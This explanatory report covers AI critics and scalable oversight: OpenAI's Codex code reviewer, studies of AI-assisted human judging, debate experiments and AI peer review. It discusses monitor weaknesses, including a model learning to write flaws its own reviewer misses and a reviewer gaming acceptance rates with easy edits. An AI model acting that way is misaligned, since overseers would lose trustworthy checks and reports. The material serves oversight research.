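OpenAI's own description of GPT-5's training is much more general. In the model's system card, OpenAI says that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to think before they answer, and that the training data includes material from users, human trainers and researchers. That description fits training with or without a universal verifier. OpenAI has described automated checks on code during training, but for other subjects it's still unclear whether a verifier graded GPT-5's answers, how often the verifier's grades were wrong, and whether anyone read the reasons it gave.

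## 2025: OpenAI's code reviewer for engineers

In 2025, OpenAI released a critic that writes comments for working engineers, whereas DeepSeek's verifier wrote its analyses mostly for other models. The critic is part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Maja Trębacz and colleagues described it in December 2025. Trębacz, the lead author, also co-wrote the CriticGPT paper. The reviewer's comments are a user aid, because the engineer decides whether to change the code.

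OpenAI built the reviewer because coding agents were writing more code than people could check, and some of that code could contain severe bugs, introduced by accident or on purpose. Software teams already had a routine for catching bugs, in which colleagues comment on an engineer's proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the program. In a talk that the research organization FAR.AI published in November 2025, Trębacz said this routine made an AI reviewer easier to introduce than a new safety procedure. But it also meant that developers had firm expectations about how often a comment should be worth reading.

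### What CriticGPT lacked

CriticGPT wasn't suitable for deployment, but Trębacz and colleagues say that it shaped their methods. OpenAI had designed it for simpler tasks than reviewing a pull request, which changes part of a much larger program and can break files it doesn't touch.

The flaw in the "/safedir" function's path check matters only if neighboring directories have similar names and no other part of the program has already rejected unsafe paths. A reviewer can't learn either fact from the function alone. Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the diff, the lines that a change adds and removes, sometimes with a little of the surrounding code. This made their reviews fast, but they missed how the code connected to the rest of the program and its environment.

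The Codex reviewer can search all the files in a project's repository, and it reasons about the change before commenting. It also runs the code and its tests and compares the change with its stated purpose, according to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025). When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the diff and default instructions, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further.

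For part of this evaluation, experienced software engineers graded comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. They found that GPT-5-Codex, the version trained for review, made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments. Trębacz acknowledged in the talk that even very experienced engineers struggle to judge comments on code they don't maintain, so these grades aren't fully reliable. Trębacz had the same trouble with familiar code, and once spent an hour on a comment that seemed wrong before discovering that Codex was right. Checking the flaw may still have been easier than finding it, but an hour is a long time for a busy engineer to spend on one comment.

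### When a comment is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues therefore weigh the benefit of each comment against the time and trouble it may cause. They want the reviewer to make comments that maximize:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The effort of checking a comment counts whether or not the comment is correct, because the engineer has to read it and look at the code either way.

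Suppose the reviewer is 70 percent sure that the path check in a live service is unsafe. Fixing it now would save 300 minutes of work later, checking the comment takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. All the figures here are invented. The expected value is:

0.7 × 300 − 15 − 0.3 × 20 = 189 minutes

The comment is well worth making. Now suppose the reviewer is 95 percent sure that it has found a typo in a code comment in someone's personal research notebook, an example that Trębacz and colleagues mention. Fixing the typo saves 1 minute, checking takes 2, and a false alarm costs 5:

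0.95 × 1 − 2 − 0.05 × 5 = −1.3 minutes

The reviewer should keep quiet, even though it is almost certainly right. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest probability at which a comment breaks even:

(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

For the typo, the threshold is 7/6, which is more than 1, so even certainty would not justify the comment. For the path check, it is 35/320, or about 11 percent. Under the formula, a comment that is probably wrong can still be worth making if the possible bug is serious enough.

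OpenAI nevertheless prioritized precision and accepted somewhat lower recall. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people bypass a slow or noisy tool, which then protects nobody. The formula should count this loss of trust as part of the time lost to a false alarm. If that time rises from 20 minutes to 500 because engineers start ignoring later comments, the reviewer should post its comment about the path check only if the comment is at least 64 percent likely to be correct.

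When Codex reviews code on GitHub, it flags only problems in its two highest priority levels, P0 and P1, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*. Teams can change which problems qualify by putting guidelines in a file called AGENTS.md. For example, a team that cares about typos in its documentation can tell Codex to treat them as P1. This lets teams adjust the balance between precision and recall in plain English.

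### What engineers did with the comments

OpenAI tried the reviewer within the Codex team, then across the company, and then released it to customers. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, as well as every pull request inside OpenAI. More than 80 percent of the reactions to its comments were positive, though this figure excludes people who didn't react.

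Trębacz and colleagues report that authors changed their code after 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36 percent of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely by itself, and 46 percent of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53 percent of the comments on human-written pull requests. Multiplying 36 by 46 percent does not give the share of Codex-written pull requests that were fixed, because the first figure counts pull requests and the second counts comments, and one pull request can receive several comments.

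The acceptance rate doesn't measure how often the reviewer is correct. Engineers may accept a needless change because it looks harmless, especially since Codex can make the edit. They may also ignore a correct comment because the problem can wait, or because they wrongly think the comment is mistaken, as Trębacz did at first. Suppose engineers act on 53 of 100 comments. If 8 of those 53 are wrong and 15 of the ignored ones are right, the reviewer was correct 60 times. If 20 of the 53 are wrong and only 5 of the ignored ones are right, it was correct 38 times.

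The gap between 46 and 53 percent is hard to interpret for the same reason. The reviewer may make worse comments on AI-written code, or people may put less effort into code they didn't write. Acceptance rates also don't measure how many bugs the reviewer failed to mention.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) is an independent study of some of these problems. It covers 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers on open-source Python projects. Developers had marked 54.8 percent of Codex's comments as resolved, compared with 67.2 percent of Cursor's and 72.9 percent of GitHub Copilot's. The Codex figure is close to OpenAI's own, but the two measure different things, because a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code.

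Codex's lower rate doesn't show that it was the least accurate of the three. Almost 89 percent of its resolved comments were about functional defects, meaning code that is missing or does the wrong thing. Copilot's resolved comments covered many subjects, and about a fifth were about documentation, which is often easy to fix. The Codex sample was also much smaller, with 2,267 comments compared with Copilot's 45,668.

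Developers left most of the unresolved comments without a reply, so nobody knows why they didn't act on them. The researchers read 470 of the discussions that did take place. In 112, the developer explained that the code was intentional. In 67, the comment was wrong. In 114, almost a quarter, the developer had accepted the advice but hadn't marked the comment as resolved.

The acceptance rate also seems to depend partly on how easy a comment is to act on. Developers used 75.5 percent of comments that included a ready-made code suggestion and 64.6 percent of those that didn't. Comments with suggestions may have dealt with simpler problems, although the difference remained when the researchers accounted for the comments' length, clarity and type of explanation.

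Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, tested Codex in a way that relies less on engineers' reactions. According to an OpenAI customer story, Datadog reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to past incidents and had Codex review them. The bugs in such a test clearly matter, because they have already caused trouble. However, the test doesn't measure false alarms, because it leaves out the many changes that caused no incident.

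### When the writer and the reviewer are the same model

Codex uses the same model to write code and to review it, so a gap in the model's knowledge can affect both, as with Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4. Training could worsen this if the model learned to write code with flaws that its own reviews don't catch.

Trębacz and colleagues say there is no clean way to measure this directly, so they compare how often the reviewer finds problems worth fixing in Codex's code and in code written by people. They conclude that the reviewer has remained similarly effective on both. This is weak reassurance, because the reviewer would comment less on Codex's code if Codex wrote bugs the reviewer couldn't see, but also if Codex wrote fewer bugs. They also don't report how often the reviewer comments on human-written pull requests, so readers can't compare that rate with the 36 percent.

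Trębacz and colleagues ran a more controlled test on problems in OpenAI's own code that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, varying how much computation the new reviewer could use. The reviewer found a large share of the serious problems even with a small fraction of the computation the model had used to write the code, and extra computation mostly reduced false alarms. They explain that writing a correct change can require a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong may take only one good guess and a test. Too little computation may have limited CriticGPT on competition programs, but the Codex result suggests that a stronger critic with tools can often find problems with much less computation than the writer used.

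However, the reviewer was consistently better at finding the known problems in human-written code, and reducing its computation lowered its performance more on code written by a model. Like the 2024 test on ChatGPT's mistakes, this test included only problems that someone had already caught.

Trębacz and colleagues also warn about over-reliance, where a team treats a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe. In the talk, Trębacz said that OpenAI had already begun to see people depend on the reviewer in this way, although the problem wasn't yet prominent. OpenAI's main evidence against serious harm is that fewer merged pull requests needed bug fixes later. OpenAI gives no figures, and the decline could have other causes, such as better models writing the code.

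The risks of over-reliance and a shared blind spot add to each other. If engineers stop looking closely whenever the reviewer finds nothing, they will be less likely to catch the bugs that the model can't see.

### One critic for training and another for people

Trębacz and colleagues advise against using the same critic to train a model and to review engineers' code. OpenAI uses automated checks at scale when it trains models to write code, and wants those checks to catch as many mistakes as possible. "It is acceptable for these reward models to be over-sensitive," they write.

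The comment formula helps explain the difference. During training, no engineer spends time checking the comment or loses patience after a false alarm, so a suspicion that would be a nuisance in a pull request can still be useful. In the path example, if checking takes no time and a false alarm again wastes only 20 minutes, the break-even probability falls to 20/320, or about 6 percent, from 64 percent when an engineer's trust was at stake.

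False alarms in training still do some harm, because they penalize good code. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too heavily to satisfy an over-sensitive grader may become overly cautious or write in an odd style. It might, for example, learn to add checks for situations that can never occur, which engineers would then have to read.

A check used in training can also draw on details of the task that an outside reviewer wouldn't have, so it can strictly check whether the model followed its instructions. The reviewer that engineers use has to infer what the author wanted from an incomplete description, and it must not insist that its inference is right. An unusual line of code might be a bug, or it might be there for a reason that nobody wrote down. In the open-source discussions, developers who rejected a comment most often said that the code was there for such a reason.

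This advice is also among the clearest evidence of how OpenAI trains its coding models. The company uses automated checks as reward models for code, and expects them to raise false alarms that it would not tolerate in a product. But Trębacz and colleagues don't say whether these checks write critiques or only give scores, how much of the reward depends on them, or how they are related to CriticGPT. OpenAI also monitors how well the engineers' reviewer grades code written by Codex, but doesn't say whether it uses those grades in training. Critiques may therefore have become a training signal for OpenAI's coding models, but this account doesn't establish that they did.

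The engineers' responses could also be used in training. In the talk, Trębacz said that deploying the reviewer gives OpenAI "extra training signals for recursive reward modeling," the plan that Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018. When engineers fix the code or give a comment a thumbs-down in their ordinary work, they provide some evidence about whether the comment was good. OpenAI could train the next reviewer on that evidence, much as it trained CriticGPT on labelers' rankings.

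Trębacz presented this as an opportunity and didn't say that OpenAI had already trained a model this way. The talk also included a warning that relying on such measures could favor what is easy to measure over what matters most. A reviewer rewarded for comments that engineers accept might learn to suggest small, convenient edits and avoid problems that take an hour to understand.

### From extra reviewer to gatekeeper

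*Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) reports that by July 2026, the number of pull requests OpenAI's staff submitted each week had more than doubled since the fourth quarter. It introduces written rules that give the reviewer information the code may not reveal. In one example, someone tidying up the Codex repository renames a notification from "rawResponseItem/completed" to "rawResponseItem/done". The program still compiles after this one-line change, but another OpenAI service listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notification. The code marks the notification as experimental, so without a written rule against the change, a reviewer might reasonably think it safe.

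OpenAI tested such rules on changes that broke them and on similar changes that didn't. With the rules, the reviewer reported 98 percent of the violations it was supposed to find, compared with 58.3 percent without them. This is a large improvement in finding problems that someone had anticipated and written down, but it is little evidence of how well the reviewer finds unexpected bugs. Broad rules tended to produce noise, so Srikanth recommends a few narrow ones that describe a safe alternative.

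At that point, OpenAI still called Codex "an additional reviewer" and left enforcement to tests and required approvals. By September, an AI security review also checked every pull request by an OpenAI engineer and could block it without a person's involvement, according to Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026), a summary of an article in The New Stack. Thibault Sottiaux, a co-author of the December account, argued that engineers could now spend less time reviewing code and more time discussing its purpose and design before anyone writes it.

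Engineers have less reason to read an AI reviewer's critique when it approves their code than when it blocks it. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, now lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from its maintainers. The system is modeled on one that Meta uses for low-risk changes, and OpenAI and Anthropic have described similar arrangements that keep people involved in risky changes. OpenAI has also applied the idea to its agents' actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or rejects some actions that previously needed the user's permission.

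It isn't clear that AI review has relieved human reviewers. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Murphy-Hill (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and interviewed 24. Those who used AI for review didn't report less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. The busiest teams may have been the most likely to use it, which could hide a benefit. Still, the developers thought it more useful for their organizations to give people time for review, deal with problems earlier, and direct reviewers' attention to what matters most.

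Many code changes now get no recorded review. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents' activity on GitHub, counted about 1.8 million merged pull requests by Codex over eight weeks in September and October 2026. Only 3.5 percent had any review recorded before the merge, including reviews by bots. Many of these pull requests were probably in small personal projects, and a developer can run a Codex review without leaving a record on GitHub. In a separate sample limited to company-owned projects and those with at least ten stars, a measure of popularity, a person other than the author had reviewed 28.6 percent of the merged pull requests.

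## 2025 and 2026: whether AI help makes human judges more accurate

An engineer may change code after an AI comment even if the comment was wrong. To find out whether AI help makes people's judgments more accurate, researchers need to compare people's answers with and without help on questions with known answers. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 did this. Most of them tested quotations, suggested answers or arguments instead of critiques, but a labeler who reads a critique also has to use the help when it is right and resist it when it is wrong.

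### Quotations without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared nine forms of help for people judging whether a sentence is accurate. "Complementarity" means that people and an AI system do better together than either does alone. People recruited online rated 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users, and the researchers scored the ratings against the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers.

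They also built an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains what they imply about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as the fact-checker's confidence. The fact-checker judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly, while people working alone were right 75.1 percent of the time.

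People still did better on the sentences the AI fact-checker was least sure about. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or less, it was right 60.5 percent of the time, and the majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3 percent. Using human votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

The researchers tested whether AI help made people more accurate on the 280 hard sentences. One group worked without it, and nine others each saw different parts of the AI fact-checker's output, with an average of 72 people per group. The table gives individual accuracy for three of the groups. The 45 percent is calculated from the paper's other figures.

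| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did very well when the AI was right but worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, which cancelled most of the benefit. They over-relied on the AI even though the researchers had warned them that the information could be misleading. Quotations alone helped when the AI was right, did no harm when it was wrong, and were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy.

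On the sentences the AI got wrong, seeing the verdict alone did not cause a statistically clear drop in judges' accuracy, but seeing it with reasoning or a confidence score did. A critique usually combines a conclusion with an argument, so it resembles a verdict with reasoning. For the "/safedir" function, a developer could instead show the labeler the path "/safedir-backup/passwords.txt" and what the function does with it, and let the labeler decide whether that is a flaw.

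Jain and colleagues also tested a form of debate in which raters saw two complete fact-checks that argued for opposite verdicts. Accuracy was 64.9 percent, not significantly different from that of raters working alone. The debate didn't mislead raters when the AI's usual verdict was wrong, but it didn't help them when that verdict was right. It was twice as long as the next longest form of help, and raters may have ignored it. The researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides, so a model trained to do so might have helped more.

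The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate for getting at least 80 percent of their answers right. Even with this offer, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong.

Practice made a bigger difference. In a later round, when the same pool of raters had more experience, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Quotations no longer helped these raters measurably, and the full output, including the verdict and confidence score, made them significantly less accurate than they were with no help. Labelers who do similar work for months might also stop benefiting from help that was useful when they started.

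Practice may also partly explain the paper's best result. The combined system reached 91.3 percent when it used votes from human raters who had seen quotations, two points more than with unaided votes. The researchers had opened the experiment with quotations to people from the earlier rounds, and they acknowledge that experience may have contributed to the raters' high accuracy.

### More right answers but fewer corrections

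In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied a much wider range of tasks. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was lying. For most of the analysis, they used the most common answer among three raters as the human answer to each question.

The researchers tested two kinds of help other than critiques. In the first, Claude Sonnet suggested up to three answers, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order, and raters didn't see how confident the model was. In the second, Gemini divided the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

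People were right on 62.5 percent of the questions without help, 61.7 percent with suggested answers and 64.5 percent with subtasks. These averages are close, but the help greatly changed which questions people got right. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, human accuracy fell from 36.7 percent without help to 20.6 percent with suggested answers. On questions that Gemini got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.2 percent to 21.8 percent with subtasks.

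The next table converts the results for subtasks into approximate numbers of right answers per 1,000 questions.

| Gemini's own answer | Questions | Right without help | Right with subtasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 634 | 493 | 565 | +72 |
| Wrong | 366 | 132 | 80 | −52 |
| All | 1,000 | 625 | 645 | +20 |

With subtasks, people got 20 more questions right in total. They got 72 more right among the questions Gemini could already answer, but corrected 52 fewer of its mistakes. Gemini alone gave 634 right answers, so the main reason to collect human ratings is to catch its mistakes. A reward model trained on the aided ratings would have more accurate labels on average, but would learn more of Gemini's errors.

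Some of the lost corrections involved safety. People judged 89.7 percent of the unsafe plans correctly without help, 81.2 percent with suggested answers, and 84.9 percent with subtasks. Both kinds of help made them more accurate about safe plans.

Raters often missed the right answer even when it was among the model's suggestions. When the model's top suggestion was wrong but another was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 percent of the time on the questions about lying, and 16 percent of the time on a set about which reply people had preferred in a conversation. Choosing at random among three suggestions would have been more accurate. Raters couldn't see how the model ranked its suggestions, so they probably found the wrong answers it ranked first convincing in themselves.

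Subtasks were supposed to direct raters to the parts that the model couldn't do, but Gemini's confidence was rarely low enough for it to leave any blank, so raters mostly reviewed answers it had already written. On questions about different cultures, it filled in 96 percent of the subtasks, and in 86.5 percent of sessions it left none for the rater.

The study was observational, so the help may not have caused all of these differences. The researchers collected data for the conditions in separate studies and have no record that they assigned raters at random. They also used a different model for each kind of help, so the results can't show which kind is better. The model's "own answer" is the one it gave when working alone, which could differ from what the raters saw. On two of the eight datasets, the model could search the web when it worked alone but not when it was helping people.

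Other results support the basic pattern. Jain and colleagues found the same trade-off when they showed people a verdict with reasoning. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people the AI's top two answers to questions it was unsure about. Human accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the AI's 37.7 percent. The gain came mainly from people adopting correct suggestions, not from overruling wrong ones.

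### Critiques and debates

Controlled tests of critiques themselves are rarer. One of the closest is in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full-time as data annotators, to answer multiple-choice questions in math and English that were too hard for most of them. In one condition, participants saw two answers from an AI model. In another, they also saw two critiques in which the same model compared the answers and gave its own conclusion. Each percentage in the table is based on 64 answers.

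| Questions and model | AI answers only | AI answers and critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Math, Qwen2.5-7B | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| Math, Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 67.2% | 64.1% |

Across all four rows, people gave 159 right answers out of 256 without critiques and 165 with them. The six-answer difference could easily be due to chance. Wen and colleagues describe the results as promising because people were usually more accurate than the AI output they were reading. But that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critiques, since people were also more accurate than the AI when they saw no critiques.

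Critiques written by people helped more than the models' did. When other participants wrote both the answers and the critiques, seeing the critiques raised accuracy in all five tests, including from 82.5 to 90.6 percent in school math. In the 2022 study of summaries, labelers comparing two answers also benefited clearly from human critiques but not from a model's. The experiment with the two Qwen models gives little idea of how much a 2026 critic model would help, because both are far weaker than current models.

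Two larger experiments tested debates, in which each side can criticize the other's case. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after an exchange with AI systems. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent among those who saw a debate, and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent among those who heard a single AI adviser argue for one side.

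Carro, Mester and colleagues found a similar difference in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They ran five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. One question was whether U.S. policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. In the debates, participants chose an answer, read arguments for opposite answers from two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three short turns, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

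The debate group's accuracy started below the 50 percent expected from guessing and finished only modestly above it, so debate made these judges better but not reliable. The comparison also puts the single adviser at a disadvantage, because the researchers assigned it to the wrong side half the time. A critic meant to be accurate should mislead people less often. Still, a lone critique has the same basic weakness as a lone adviser, because nobody points out its errors. A second critic could do that, as Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018.

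Debate helped less reliably when the judges were other AI models rather than people. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, although the drop fell just short of statistical significance.

### Forming a judgment first

People in both debate experiments recorded an opinion before they saw any help. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this step with other kinds of help too. The step is meant to reduce anchoring, in which the first answer someone sees pulls their judgment toward it. People who have already reached a conclusion can compare it with the AI's.

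*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments showing that this precaution isn't enough by itself. In the first, 192 people answered four difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban (an artificial language), each before and after talking to GPT-3.5. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right, and had chosen the questions so that it was right on three of the four. People's final answers were 71 percent accurate, below the 75 percent they would have reached by always accepting the model's answer.

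Half of the participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they moved less toward the model's answer and did better on the questions the model got wrong. The second finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the planned tests. But it agrees with the debate results, and suggests that reading an argument for the other answer can protect people against a model's confident mistake.

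The second experiment more closely resembled how a critique is supposed to work. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered up to 48 questions. For each question, they estimated which answer was right, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate.

For instance, GPT-4 had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry," and it based its choice on the claim that "klaku" means "cry" and "krixa" means "scream." The first step on the list was to look up both words. For every question GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that at least one item on the list was likely to lead a nonexpert toward the right answer, but they often judged fewer than half of the items likely to do so.

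The lists made no significant difference. Participants were right 73 percent of the time with them and 74 percent without, while GPT-4's answers were right 75 percent of the time. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Telling people where to look is therefore not always enough for them to find a mistake, even with 20 minutes and web access.

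In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labeled text for subjective qualities, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels closer to the model's. Models tested on the same task then scored much higher against the aided labels than against labels from people working alone. A developer who measures a critic by how often aided labelers agree with it could likewise overestimate its accuracy.

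In the emission-table experiment in *Bias in the Loop*, people who were more skeptical of AI were more accurate overall, but they also mistakenly changed more of the AI's correct entries.

Some organizers have had people make their own judgments before seeing AI feedback. At ICLR 2025, a large AI conference, researchers ran a randomized trial in which an AI system commented on more than 20,000 peer reviews. According to *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), reviewers received the comments about an hour after submitting their reviews and could then choose whether to revise them, so the AI system couldn't influence the first version. The researchers designed the trial to reduce vague reviews, so it doesn't measure whether reviewers became better at telling good papers from bad ones.

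### AI reviews at a conference

Another conference, AAAI-26, provided AI critiques of the papers themselves to help authors and reviewers. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labeled AI review in addition to at least two human reviews.

The system described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then wrote a review, criticized its own draft and revised it. The final review listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score or recommendation to accept or reject the paper. The whole process took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

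The organizers then surveyed authors, reviewers and the senior researchers who oversee decisions, and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated reviews on a five-point scale from −2 to 2, and the AI reviews scored higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The differences were largest for identifying technical errors (0.67) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). But respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues, make technical errors of their own and offer unhelpful suggestions. CriticGPT had similar faults when it worked alone.

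Only 13.8 percent of the reviewers and senior researchers who responded said that the AI review had changed how they evaluated or interpreted the paper, while 55.6 percent disagreed. Yet 46.6 percent agreed that it had found concerns that would have been hard for a person to catch. Many of those concerns may have been real but too small to affect a decision. Some reviewers may also have changed their minds later, since the survey went out when the reviews were released or when the first decisions were made, before the final discussions of the remaining papers.

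The survey can't show whether the reviews led to better decisions. Responding was optional, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. Authors favored the AI reviews more than reviewers did, perhaps partly because an AI review couldn't recommend rejecting their paper. Even if many more reviewers had changed their evaluations, the organizers would have had no correct answers to check whether the changes were improvements.

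### Whether the reader can check the flaw

Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) argue in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* that peer review will always lack an answer key. A reviewer can check whether a paper leaves out a required detail, but some technical errors stay hidden until other researchers examine the work more closely. Judgments of novelty and importance can't be reliably checked at the time of the decision. Better AI reviewers wouldn't remove that uncertainty, so Wang and colleagues want someone other than the author of a critique to check its evidence before the critique counts toward a decision.

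*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) mathematically analyzes a person who questions an AI system before accepting its answer. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim pass and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

Suppose a check lets a false claim pass 20 percent of the time and the person running it makes a mistake 10 percent of the time. The false claim then survives one check at most 30 percent of the time. If the person runs three such checks and the errors are independent, it survives all three at most 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 percent of the time. But if the person misunderstands the question in the same way each time, the second and third checks add little.

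The "/safedir" critique does well by this standard because a labeler can test the path it names. The test will almost certainly show whether the critic invented the problem, so the labeler doesn't need to understand the critic's argument or trust its verdict. The quotations in Google DeepMind's experiment had some of the same advantage. A program guaranteed that each one came word for word from the search results, so raters only had to decide whether the source was trustworthy and what the quotation implied.

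## Whether training use was the purpose or a side effect

Developers already use critics to grade models, although the evidence that critiques make human judges more accurate is still mixed. OpenAI's researchers planned from the start to use critiques in training, so this was not a safety tool later repurposed for capabilities work. The dispute is mostly about whether people had to stay involved, whether the work sped up AI progress, and whether others would have done it anyway.

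### What the researchers said they wanted

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues hoped for a "better training signal on difficult tasks", which was part of a larger plan. That August, OpenAI described its whole alignment program as "engineering a scalable training signal for very smart AI systems" that follows human intent. It acknowledged that the hardest parts of alignment might lie elsewhere, but said such a signal would still be necessary.

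Both documents assumed that people would do the judging. OpenAI listed critiques as one way to help human evaluators, along with chapter summaries for people judging a summary of a whole book. Saunders and colleagues compared two ways to train a model with critiques, both using human judgments as training data. In one, labelers rate answers after reading critiques, and the model learns to write answers in which these labelers find no flaws. In the other, a short form of debate, labelers judge only the critique, and an answer counts as good if the critique of it isn't helpful.

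The researchers supported this design with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Ordinary RLHF resembles problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check, because the model finds an answer and a person checks it. Critiques extend the method to a harder question, whether there is an answer that nobody can validly object to. A model searches for an objection, and the person only has to recognize whether it is valid. In this analogy, the problems the method can handle depend on how well the person can check objections.

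Saunders and colleagues also considered why anyone should train on critiques if a plain flaw score picks better answers. In a passage they labeled highly speculative, they suggested that an understandable process may be worth having even if it works less well at first. Developers have little insight into how a system trained only on outcomes will behave in new situations. This argument is much weaker if nobody reads the critiques.

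Yet in the same study, the researchers replaced a person's verdict on each critique with the model's own helpfulness score and used that score to choose between two summaries. The results were noisy, but the automatic version seemed about as good as having a person check one critique. The researchers expected any difference to disappear in very large models, because predicting which critiques people find helpful should become easy. OpenAI's stated plan included a human judge, but its researchers had already considered how a model could do the judging instead.

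Jan Leike's description of the goal makes oversight and capability hard to separate. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk published by FAR.AI, he asked how developers could get models to do their best on tasks too hard for paid labelers to answer. He proposed giving people the easier job of evaluating answers, with AI help. If that works, the model performs better on hard tasks, which a developer with no interest in safety would also want.

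### The argument that oversight speeds up capabilities

A developer that can grade harder tasks can train on them, and its models then get better at them. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) discusses the argument that scalable oversight is therefore "late-stage capabilities" work. It holds that once models outperform crowdworkers, the quality of human labels limits further training, and a better source of feedback removes that limit. The paper lists this among arguments it calls dubious for relying on intuition. The list also includes the opposite argument, that nobody could supervise superhuman systems without scalable oversight.

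They measured how closely various safety tests track general ability. They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of those scores that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation and served as each model's capabilities score.

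The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, its formula is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two lists rank five models identically except that the top two are swapped, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90 percent.

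| Test | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 88.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 77.7% |
| Sycophancy (higher score means less flattery) | −66.8% |

Researchers have used QuALITY and GPQA in oversight experiments. The capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that many oversight methods developed on questions like those in QuALITY and GPQA tend to be "repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement." They add that some researchers now use the term "scalable oversight" for work that mainly improves performance in mathematics.

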